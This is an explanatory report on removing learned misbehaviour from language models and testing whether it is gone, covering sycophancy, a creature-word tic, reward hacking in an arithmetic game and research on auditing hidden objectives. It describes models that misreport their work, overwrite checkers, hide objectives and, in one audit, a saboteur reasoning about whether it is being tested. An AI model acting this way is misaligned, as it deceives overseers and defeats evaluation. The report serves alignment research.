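OpenAI could roll back the update without working out which change had caused the problem. It was still testing fixes to its training when it announced that users had the earlier version back. That version may still have been sycophantic, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but its training did not include the faulty update. The rollback did not change the reward. To keep the next update from bringing the problem back, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback, add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat personality faults as reasons to block a launch.

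A developer that finds the fault before release can keep the old model in service. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the tests. The new model was less likely to give up on a task, but it was not always honest about what it had done. It also continued without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

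If the same training that makes a model persistent also makes it overstep, OpenAI could not fix the overstepping just by deleting one reward. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the company planned to investigate the cause while continuing to refine the underlying model. It is unclear whether "underlying model" means the model that had already regressed or the base model from pretraining, which would not contain a fault learned in post-training.

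OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles the honesty problem in GPT-6.1. The new model may have inherited it, or similar training may have produced it again.

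### Storing the behaviour where it can be deleted

A developer who expects a reward to teach something unwanted can arrange for the model to learn it in separate parameters. The technique is called gradient routing. A gradient tells the training process how to change each parameter, and routing blocks some of those changes for chosen examples. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built a version for language models called GRAFT:

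1. The developer freezes the existing model and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. The model writes rollouts with both adapters switched on, and a monitor flags those that show the unwanted behaviour.
3. A flagged rollout updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Every other rollout updates both adapters.
4. In parallel, the model trains with only the retain adapter switched on, usually on a related task that offers no way to cheat.
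5. When training ends, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The idea is related to inoculation prompting, but the removable part is a set of parameters rather than an instruction. The monitor determines which parameters change but does not affect the rollout's reward. In the basic method, misbehaviour that the monitor misses therefore earns no more reward than misbehaviour it catches.

In one of the smaller experiments, SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, learned something close to a verbal tic. It answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it earned another 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor recognised all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

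Even a bonus this small is enough, because GRPO scales scores by their spread within each group. A developer who penalised "goblin" but overlooked a slight preference for "imp" could get the same result.

Across six small tasks of this kind, GRAFT left less unwanted behaviour than penalties or filtering did, but the model often learned the intended task less well. GRAFT still used a penalty during the small share of training steps that had only the retain adapter.

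In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game in which it had to reach a target from given numbers, such as 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It returned both a solution and the program that checked the solution. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, deleting the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected every replaced check but neither of the other tricks. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7 per cent of its answers.

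With a reward penalty, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the check in up to 38 per cent of answers while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in 1.6 per cent. In a version of the game that made cheating impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

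When the researchers updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of answers, so deletion alone does not explain the improvement. Tricks that the monitor could not detect never became common under GRAFT, probably because the model already earned the maximum reward by replacing the check, and another trick could not raise it further.

Ward and colleagues also tested a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using records of coding agents. Half of the records showed cheating, and the simulated monitor had labelled only a fifth of those. When given 99 new tasks and a prompt to subvert them, the GRAFT model cheated on none, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers note that ignoring such a prompt is not always desirable,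 because it means disobeying the user.

Gradient routing can remove a habit only if it is running while the model learns that habit. If the habit is already spread through a finished model's ordinary parameters, the developer has to go back to a model without it and repeat the relevant training. Routing can also discard useful skills, because rollouts that the monitor does not flag update both adapters, including the one that is later removed. And if the model comes to cheat in every rollout, it has no honest answers to learn from.

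Deleting the forget adapter removes whatever it stored, but the model could already cheat a little before training, and the retain adapter learned from rollouts that the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues' main experiments end with the deletion, so they do not establish whether a later reward with the same loophole would revive the habit unusually fast.

### Unlearning the link between a context and a behaviour

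Unlearning can start from a finished model, but a behaviour is harder to specify than a fact. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) give the example of a model that knows where Concorde was assembled but agrees with the user's wrong answer when the system prompt tells it to keep the user happy. The developer needs to break the link between the instruction to please and the false answer, and deleting the model's knowledge of Concorde would not do that.

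To find that link, the researchers asked the model each question twice, with and without pressure to deceive. They kept a question only if the model answered truthfully without the pressure and contradicted that answer under pressure. The resulting collection is called a contrastive forget set. Of the candidate sycophancy questions, 36.5 per cent qualified with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and 17.6 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

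They compared several ways of training on these pairs, including:

- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** makes the deceptive answer less likely, without specifying what should replace it.
- **Counterfactual distillation** trains the model to respond under pressure exactly as it did without pressure, including its reasoning.
- **PACT**, the researchers' own method, uses the same honest response but first adds a short passage in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to let it change the answer. It also trains on ordinary system-prompt tasks, such as keeping a secret or following a format.

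The table gives the results for QwQ-32B and then for the R1-based model.

| Method | Deceptive answers under pressure | System-prompt instructions followed | Secrets kept, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% / 50.4% | 94.2% / 82.4% | 27 / 28 |
| NPO | 2.5% / 25.0% | 96.6% / 82.6% | 18 / 25 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 0.7% / 2.5% | 74.8% / 54.8% | 2 / 2 |
| PACT | 1.0% / 2.5% | 93.6% / 81.4% | 28 / 25 |

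Counterfactual distillation removed nearly all of the deception, but the models began to ignore the system prompt, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. A model that was supposed to help keep a surprise secret often revealed it. QwQ-32B always obeyed an instruction never to use commas before distillation, but obeyed it only 20 per cent of the time afterwards. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, because those tests do not use system prompts.

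The cause is the training data. The model generated its honest responses from prompts without the pressure, so the responses contain no sign of it. Training the model to give those responses to prompts with the pressure teaches it to ignore that part of the prompt. Both parts of PACT were necessary to prevent this. The added passages stopped the models from ignoring the instruction, and the ordinary tasks taught them to keep following harmless instructions.

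A developer could make the same mistake with the Nerdy prompt. Training the model to answer the same way with the prompt as without it would remove the extra goblins, but it would also remove the playfulness, and the model might start to ignore other personality instructions. It would be safer to train on answers that are still nerdy but don't mention goblins, along with examples of the model following other system prompts.

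NPO had a different weakness. It makes particular words less likely, which can leave the style around them intact. When the researchers checked 25 flagged answers from QwQ-32B, 20 had dropped the false claim but kept the flattery, with phrases such as "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!"

The removal carried over to some prompts not used in training. Counterfactual distillation reduced the share of answers flagged as deceptive from 23–75 per cent to 3–10 per cent on tests with three reworded instructions and with pressure placed in the user's message. With personas that gave the model a reason to lie about facts, however, deception only about halved, from 44 to 21 per cent in one model and from 35 to 18 per cent in the other.

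### How quickly the deception returned

Tang and Khanna then trained the repaired models on deceptive answers. These figures are for answers that an automatic text match flagged on new questions, so they differ slightly from the audited rates above.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After ten steps on deceptive answers from the forget set | After ten steps on answers to unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
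| QwQ-32B, counterfactual distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| QwQ-32B, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1-based, counterfactual distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| R1-based, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The original rates were 71.1 per cent for QwQ-32B and 63.1 per cent for the other model, so ten small updates restored most or all of the behaviour. After training on the same ten examples, the original models gave in on only 44 and 31 per cent of the questions they had previously resisted. This suggests that the repaired models were recovering an old behaviour, not learning a new one. The comparison is not exact, because it was probably harder to make the original models give in on questions they had already resisted.

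Harmless training weakened the repair much less. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the rates with counterfactual distillation were still only 2.2 and 5.8 per cent. This repair could therefore be adequate for a company that controls all further training of its model, but not for one that releases the parameters. PEARL withstood thousands of bad examples, but it was tested with other models, behaviours and training settings, so the two results don't show which method is better.

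Tang and Khanna found signs that the repaired models still detected the pressure. The main change was a shift in the later layers that counteracted the pressure's effect, which would explain why a few updates could cancel it. GPT-2 also became less toxic through changes that bypassed the old mechanism.

Adding a simulated attack to counterfactual distillation made the repair more resistant but took ten times the computation per step. Ten examples from the forget set then brought deception back to only 4.0 per cent in QwQ-32B and 10.7 per cent in the other model. But 25 examples defeated the protection in QwQ-32B, and tripling the attack's learning rate brought deception back to 72.9 and 49.5 per cent in the two models. The models also used context even less, mentioning the user in their reasoning in 7 and 4 per cent of cases, compared with more than 90 per cent for the original models.

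### Editing the model's activations

Instead of training on examples, a developer can try to remove the habit's internal representation. Suppose researchers find a direction p, of length 1, that represents the habit in the model's activations. If a layer adds Wx to the activations, where x is its input and W is a matrix of parameters, they can replace W with

W′ = (I − ppᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The edit builds the subtraction that Fein and colleagues used on reward models into the layer's parameters, so the layer no longer adds anything in the direction p. If the developer edits every layer that writes to the activations, the change works for all prompts and takes far less computation than training.

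The edit depends on how well the chosen direction isolates the habit. If the model uses the same direction for goblins in folklore and goblins in debugging advice, the edit damages both. A habit may also depend on several directions, as in the BLOCK-EM experiments, where blocked misalignment returned by another route. Later training could also change W′ so that the layer writes in the old direction again.

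Steering is a gentler version, in which the developer adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. This can reduce a behaviour immediately, as when Wang and colleagues weakened the toxic-persona feature in misaligned models, but the effect lasts only while the steering is applied, just as a line in the system prompt works only while it is there. Ward and colleagues steered towards cheating during training only, as Bhalla and colleagues did with their planted traits. This reduced cheating in the arithmetic game but did not eliminate it.

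The benefit did not reliably extend to other tasks. On one set of programming problems, the steered model wrote answers that simply matched the visible test 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 31.2 per cent with no intervention and 8.8 per cent before training.

Tang and Khanna had even less success with two unlearning methods that disrupt activations without specifying a better answer. One, SSPU, increased the rate of flagged deception in QwQ-32B from 72.0 to 87.1 per cent. The other, R²MU, reduced deception rates to zero, but only because the models no longer gave meaningful answers.

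### Distilling the repaired model into a fresh one

After suppressing a behaviour, a developer could distil the model by training a fresh copy of the base model only on its answers. The behaviour may survive in parameters of the original that rarely affect those answers, but the copy has little chance to learn a behaviour the answers don't show. Distillation could therefore come closer to removing the behaviour than suppression alone.

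In the earlier example, a repair cuts playful metaphors to 0.1 per cent of answers but leaves a goblin in a fifth of those metaphors. If the repaired model writes 100,000 answers, about 100 contain a metaphor and 20 of those mention a goblin. The developer deletes the 20 and trains a fresh copy on the rest. If a later update makes playful metaphors common again in both models, the repaired one goes back to mentioning goblins in 2 per cent of its answers. The fresh copy was trained on about 80 metaphors without goblins, so there is no particular reason to expect the same from it.

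The fresh copy has to learn from the text alone, because training it to match the repaired model's probabilities could pass on the preference for "goblin". Even then, because the two models share a base, the copy could pick up the preference through subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. Using a model with different starting weights would reduce this risk, but the developer would need another pretrained model.

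Distillation also takes more work than the other edits, because the developer has to generate a large set of answers and then fine-tune on them. The new model can lose abilities that the answers do not demonstrate. If recovering them requires reinforcement learning, the reward for that stage must be sound too.

### What full retraining adds, and where it fails

Retraining from the beginning discards every parameter that the faulty reward influenced, so the developer does not need to know where the model stored the habit, which prompts trigger it or what might reactivate it. If the data and rewards are clean, the result is the comparable model against which removal is judged. No other repair gives the same assurance, although repeating only the post-training comes close when the base model is clean.

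That condition is hard to meet. GPT-5.5 was a new model, but its fine-tuning data contained creature words that could have come from earlier models. Repeating pretraining can make the problem worse if the developer uses fresh web text, which now includes chatbot answers about goblins and many articles quoting them. An older dataset would avoid this, but the model would know less about recent events.

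Flaws left in a partly corrected reward also carry over when training restarts. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, the model trained with a penalty had rarely cheated beforehand, yet it still learned the trick that the monitor could not detect. Restarting training with the same reward could have taught it the trick again.

OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by rolling back to an earlier version, which worked because that version came from a different mix of rewards. OpenAI says that each major update to the model involved new post-training, which it describes as starting from a pretrained base model. The sycophantic version therefore apparently came from fresh post-training, and repeating the process with the same mix of rewards would probably have produced another sycophantic model.

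A model trained on perfectly clean data can still show the behaviour. Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on perfectly filtered records, and it cheated about as often as the original when a prompt told it to. Retraining can remove what the faulty reward added, but a developer has to train against the behaviour to get less of it than the base model shows.

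## What follow-up evaluation would show that the behaviour is gone?

To show that a repair has removed a behaviour and not just suppressed it, a developer has to measure how often the behaviour appears, including under prompts likely to bring it out, and then train the model further to see how easily it returns. The developer also has to compare both results with those from a model that never learned the behaviour. OpenAI has not published such an evaluation for goblins, but researchers have developed most of the methods needed for one.

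### Deciding what counts as a goblin

A search for "goblin" would give a good result for a model that had switched to gremlins. It is better to count any creature in a figure of speech that the user's question does not call for. By this definition, "this bug is a sneaky little kobold" counts, but an answer about the goblins in Tolkien does not. The developer can track three groups of words:

- **Known tics** are the creature words that OpenAI found in its training data, such as "goblin" and "raccoon".
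- **Possible substitutes** are creatures that the developer neither filtered nor penalised, such as imps and hamsters.
- **Control words** are about as common as the tics but have nothing to do with creatures or playfulness, such as "lantern" and "orchard".

If a repair makes the known tics less frequent but not the substitutes, it was too narrow and affected only the listed words, not the habit behind them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used held-out examples in a similar way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

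Control words reveal changes unrelated to the repair. Suppose mentions of goblins fall by 80 per cent, but control words also fall by 50 per cent because the new model writes shorter answers. Mentions of goblins are then at 20 per cent of their old level and control words at 50 per cent, so mentions of goblins have fallen by only 60 per cent relative to the control words.

Someone also has to decide which mentions are figures of speech. A language model can do this, but wrongly flagging one clean answer in 1,000 would produce 300 false alarms in 300,000 answers. It is safer to search for a long list of creature words and have people check the matches without knowing which model wrote them. The language model can then check a random sample of the remaining answers for creatures the list missed.

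### Choosing a model to compare with

Few developers will have the ideal baseline, a full-size model trained without the faulty reward. An older release is a weaker substitute because it may already have shown the behaviour and will differ from the current model in many other ways. A developer could instead train two smaller models with the same recipe, one with the faulty reward and one without, then repair the first and compare it with the second. This would test the repair method but not the released model.

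The baseline will usually be above zero, as it was for hint-following in the models that He and colleagues used. If a repaired model mentions goblins much less often than the baseline, it may have learned to avoid the word, which differs from never having had the habit.

### Running the same prompts on every version

Counts from live traffic can mislead because the mix of users and settings changes, as it did when OpenAI retired Nerdy. The developer should test every version on the same prompts, with the same reasoning effort, sampling settings and length limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests building test sets from past use, since earlier queries often resemble later ones. The prompts must stay out of the training data, or the model may learn to behave well only on those prompts.

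For goblins, the test should cover at least these contexts:

| Context | What to run | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Questions from past use, with no special instructions | The rate most users would see |
| Old Nerdy prompt | The same questions under the original Nerdy instructions | A habit that survives where training rewarded it |
| Other personas | An eccentric teacher, a pirate, and an instruction not to be whimsical | Cues that resemble the Nerdy prompt or mention its style |
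| Coding | Codex tasks without the instruction against creatures | A habit that the instruction was suppressing |
| Long conversations | Twenty or more turns, counting only the first mention | A habit that appears as the model drifts from its default persona |
| Other languages | The same questions in Spanish or German, with a local word list | Creatures that an English search would miss, such as "duende" or "Kobold" |

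In long conversations, only the first mention should count, because a model that has used an image once tends to repeat it.

The developer should measure the behaviour separately in each context, because a habit confined to a rarely used setting such as Nerdy could almost disappear in an overall average. An average within one context can also hide differences between prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues asked their models what they would wish for, some models trained on more insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers, against the overall trend. The developer should therefore also look at the individual prompts that produce the behaviour most often.

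### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the model produces no goblins in n answers. If the true rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Answers without a single goblin | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
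| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A service that gives a million replies a day could still produce ten goblins a day after passing the largest of these tests. One goblin among the 300,000 answers would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 100,000. To bring the limit back down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 474,000 answers in total, with no further goblins.

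Comparing two models takes a different calculation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the developer needs roughly this many answers from each model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall to detect | Answers per model |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |
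| 0.01% to 0.005% | 470,000 |

Each time the habit becomes ten times rarer, the test needs about ten times as many answers.

These numbers are for showing that a repair had some effect. Showing that the repaired model matches the baseline is harder, because a small test will usually find no significant difference even if there is one. The developer has to choose a margin in advance, for example that the repaired model must mention goblins less than twice as often as the baseline. If the two models' rates are equal, the developer needs enough answers to expect about 26 mentions from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the repaired model is within that margin. That means 26,000 answers per model at a baseline rate of 0.1 per cent, and 260,000 at 0.01 per cent.

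All of these figures assume independent answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If a developer collects m answers to each prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 prompts, 47 answers to each and a correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is 3.3 times what it would be if all the answers were independent. The 47,000 answers are therefore worth only about 14,000 independent ones. Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision. Using more prompts is better than collecting more answers to each, because extra answers cannot reveal the effect of a cue that none of the prompts contains.

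Testing many contexts also makes a false alarm more likely. Testing seven contexts after each of four training stages gives 28 comparisons. If nothing is wrong and each comparison has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 76 per cent. The developer can set a stricter threshold for each comparison, or use fresh prompts to repeat any test that raises an alarm.

### Using token probabilities to find rarer tendencies

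With access to the model's next-token probabilities, a developer can measure a tendency that is too rare to show up in a sample. Adding up the probability of a goblin at each position, and averaging over many answers, gives the expected number of mentions:

expected goblins per answer = average of Σₜ P(goblin at position t | prompt and text so far)

Suppose an answer has 500 positions and "goblin" has a probability of one in ten million at each. The model would then mention a goblin about once in 20,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain none, but the developer could still work out the rate from the probabilities in those answers. If the model splits "goblin" into several tokens, the developer multiplies their probabilities.

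Testing sampled answers works less well if the unwanted word is likely only after certain phrases. A model that overuses "goblin" might often write it after "this bug is a mischievous little", but almost never after "the meeting is at". If the repair has made phrases like the first one rare, few sampled answers will contain them. The developer can instead supply such a phrase and compare the next-word probabilities in the repaired and baseline models. If "goblin" gets 2 per cent in the repaired model and 0.1 per cent in the baseline, the repair has made the phrases rarer without removing the habit of following them with "goblin".

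Many services discard very unlikely tokens before choosing one, so users might never see a goblin even though its raw probability is above zero. If the model reasons before it answers, the developer has to sample the reasoning first, because the answer's probabilities depend on it.

Rare prompts are a separate difficulty. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability that a random input makes a model produce a particular token. Their best methods used importance sampling, which deliberately picks inputs likely to produce the token and then corrects for having done so:

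P(behaviour) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x produces the behaviour, otherwise 0], over inputs x drawn from q

A follow-up test can include more of the prompts that trigger the behaviour than real use does, then weight the results by how often those prompts occur in real use. Suppose one real prompt in 1,000 asks for a playful style, and 2 per cent of the answers to such prompts mention a goblin. A test with 1,000 playful prompts would produce about 20 answers that mention a goblin. In real use, playful prompts would produce one such answer in every 50,000 (2 per cent of one in 1,000), so finding 20 of them in random traffic would take about a million answers.

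Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities using about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input, but let each method run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling beat both ordinary sampling and methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values. But the models had at most four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens, not conversations. Importance sampling also has to find some inputs that trigger the behaviour. If it finds none, its estimate is zero even if such inputs exist.

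*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If the model has a one in ten chance of reaching each of five steps from the one before, the whole event has a one in 100,000 chance, but each step is common enough to measure. For goblins, the steps could be increasing levels of playfulness.

Comparing probabilities can also reveal words that the developer did not think to look for. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs two versions of a model on the same ordinary text, records which tokens the newer version favours more at each position, and counts how often each token appears among the largest increases. For example, a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking favours "cake" even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of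 the biases without any targeted questions. A developer could compare the repaired model with the baseline and add any unexpected creatures to the word list. The method needs the models' full next-token scores and normally requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Since it missed most of the planted biases, finding no unexpected words would be only weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

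### Trying to bring the habit back

The next test is to give three models the same further training: the repaired model, a model that never had the habit, and a copy of the second model that has received the same repair as the first. He and colleagues did not include the third model, which is necessary because corrective training can make any model more resistant to a behaviour.

The developer should train each of the three models further on two kinds of data. Training on unrelated examples, such as mathematics and customer emails, shows whether ordinary updates revive the habit. Training on a few goblin-filled answers shows how quickly the model relearns it. Any model would learn the habit from enough of these answers, so the developer should compare how many each one needs. If the control models need 300 examples before they mention goblins in 5 per cent of answers and the repaired model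 needs 40, the repair only suppressed the habit.

Results vary from run to run, so each model needs several runs. With three runs each, there is a 1 in 20 probability that all the repaired model's runs would relearn the habit faster than all of a control's by chance. With five runs each, the probability is 1 in 252.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, show how easily such tests can give the wrong answer. They re-examined two methods meant to keep models safe even when someone fine-tunes them on harmful data. The developers of both had reported good results.

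One method, RepNoise, trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. The original test always used the fine-tuning examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test five times, the original result fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates, the protected model became almost as harmful as an unprotected one in the worst run.

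The other method, TAR, is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and resist relearning it. The protected model scored about 25 per cent on four-option questions about biological weapons, the score expected from guessing. According to the original study, two of three fine-tuning attacks left the score at that level and one raised it to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the highest score for each was above 60 per cent, close to the model's score before the protection.

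Small changes in the training settings also affected whether the attack succeeded. TAR seemed to work by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. When Qi and colleagues increased the learning rate more gradually at the start and then lowered it, the attack succeeded consistently. Attacks run with standard fine-tuning software broke both protections more reliably than attacks run with the original researchers' own code.

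The format of the questions changed the result even without fine-tuning. The usual test gives a model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions to an early version of TAR in its normal chat format and read its full answers, its accuracy rose from about 25 to over 45 per cent. A later version did not have this weakness, but it was too sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

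Unrelated training provided the clearest evidence that the knowledge was still there. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its score after training on biology texts whose content the method was designed to preserve. Qi and colleagues argue that a model that has truly lost knowledge should not regain it from data that lacks that knowledge. Applying this argument to a tic requires comparison with the control models, because unrelated training can also change how often an unaffected model mentions goblins.

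The best way to combine the results depends on the behaviour. The original TAR study averaged results across 28 attacks, 20 of which applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result matters most for a harmful behaviour. For a tic, where the main risk is ordinary later training, the average over realistic updates is more useful. The developer should choose the settings and the measure before seeing any results.

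### Comparing the models internally

The developer can also look for traces of the habit in the model's activations. They can run the affected and baseline models on the same text and average the difference between their activations, which gives a direction that separates the two models. If the repaired model is still shifted from the baseline in that direction, the repair has not removed every trace of the habit.

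Internal traces of a behaviour can remain detectable even when questioning the model reveals nothing. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Marks and colleagues' model using Llama 3.3 70B and trained it not to reveal its objective. An internal feature became active when the model exploited various reward-model flaws, for example by recommending films or adding unnecessary decimal places. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, so its activity alone would not prove that the model had a learned behaviour.

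This evidence can support the other tests but not replace them. A repaired model may differ internally from the baseline in ways that never affect its answers, so a remaining difference is only a reason to test relearning more carefully.

### How often auditors find hidden behaviours

The tests so far assume that the developer knows what to look for. But a repair can create a new problem or leave part of the old one somewhere unexpected, so the developer may ask auditors to examine the model without telling them what to expect.

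Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that exploited flaws in reward models and concealed this when asked. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. The training data included documents that explicitly described the invented flaws, which probably made the task too easy for the teams that could search it. There would be no such documents for a habit learned from many small rewards.

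Prompting methods that work on one model may fail on another. Asking Marks and colleagues' model to write the user's next message revealed information about the flaws in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a description of the assistant's odd behaviour did so in 11.4 per cent. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried each method 100 times on the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero. The difference is real for the second method, but 100 attempts are too few to tell for the first, because a method that works 1.2 per cent of the time would fail on all 100 about 30 per cent of the time.

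In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

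| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model, average across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool had another language model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. With the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

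The investigator easily found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. It rarely found a behaviour that depended on who was asking, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When it had a tool that made the model write users' messages, it found the feedback behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model often wrote as someone who claimed to work at Anthropic. A developer could also make a repaired model write users' messages and check them for the kinds of prompt that accompanied goblins in training.

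A clean audit is therefore only modest evidence that no problem remains. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden problem remains, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 35.5 per cent of such problems, a clean report lowers the chance to 39 per cent. With the tool that finds 58 per cent, the chance falls to 30 per cent. The goblin habit should be easier to find than most of these behaviours, because the developer already knows about it and has not trained the model to conceal it.

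Human review can catch what an automated auditor's summaries miss. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five in under two hours. The auditor's summaries and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had scored individual conversations correctly almost every time, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. If a behaviour is rare, someone should therefore read the worst-scoring answers as well as the averages.

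### When the model can recognise a test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' audits, a saboteur received an order to release an AI model without permission. In its reasoning, it considered whether the situation was a test and noted that refusing might earn it more autonomy for later sabotage, then it refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. The researchers had not trained their saboteurs to recognise tests or hide from them, and they describe the lack of such models as an important gap in their work.

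A model has no comparable reason to hide goblins, but the style of a test can still affect whether they appear. If the corrective training used short, tidy questions, the habit may have faded on those but survived in real conversations. Suppose the model suppresses the habit on 80 per cent of test prompts because they look like tests, and responds to the rest as it would in real use. After 300,000 clean answers, the highest plausible rate in real use would be 1 in 20,000, five times what the rule of three would otherwise give. If the model recognised every test prompt, the result would provide no evidence about real use.

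Prompts taken from real conversations reduce this problem. The developer can also compare the test results with live traffic for similar requests, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested. A lack of such remarks is weak evidence that the model did not detect the test, because a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.

### Checking side effects and testing again

A repair can damage behaviour the developer wants to keep, so the evaluation should include a few hundred prompts for which a creature is the right answer, such as questions about folklore, fantasy games or the goblin shark. With 200 prompts per model, the test would probably detect a fall in correct answers from 98 to 90 per cent. The developer should also check whether the model can still be playful when asked, follow other system prompts and perform its ordinary tasks as well as before. Tests of general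 knowledge alone can miss such damage, as the experiments on unlearning deception showed.

The evaluation applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Preference training, reinforcement learning or a new dataset could bring the habit back, so after each stage the developer should repeat the tests that take less computation. OpenAI could do this by tracking goblin mentions, as it did when it studied how the habit spread. The relearning tests take more computation, so a developer might run them only on the version it plans to release.

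The next model needs the same tests, even if its developer trains it from a clean base model, because its training data may include answers from the repaired model. Reusing the prompts makes the two models' results comparable, and adding some new ones each time helps detect whether a model has learned the old ones.

### Reading the results together

In the table, "at baseline" means the test was large enough to show that the repaired model's rate is within the chosen margin of the unaffected model's rate.

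| Ordinary prompts | Prompts with cues | Further training, compared with both controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At baseline | At baseline | Habit returns no faster than in the controls | Removed |
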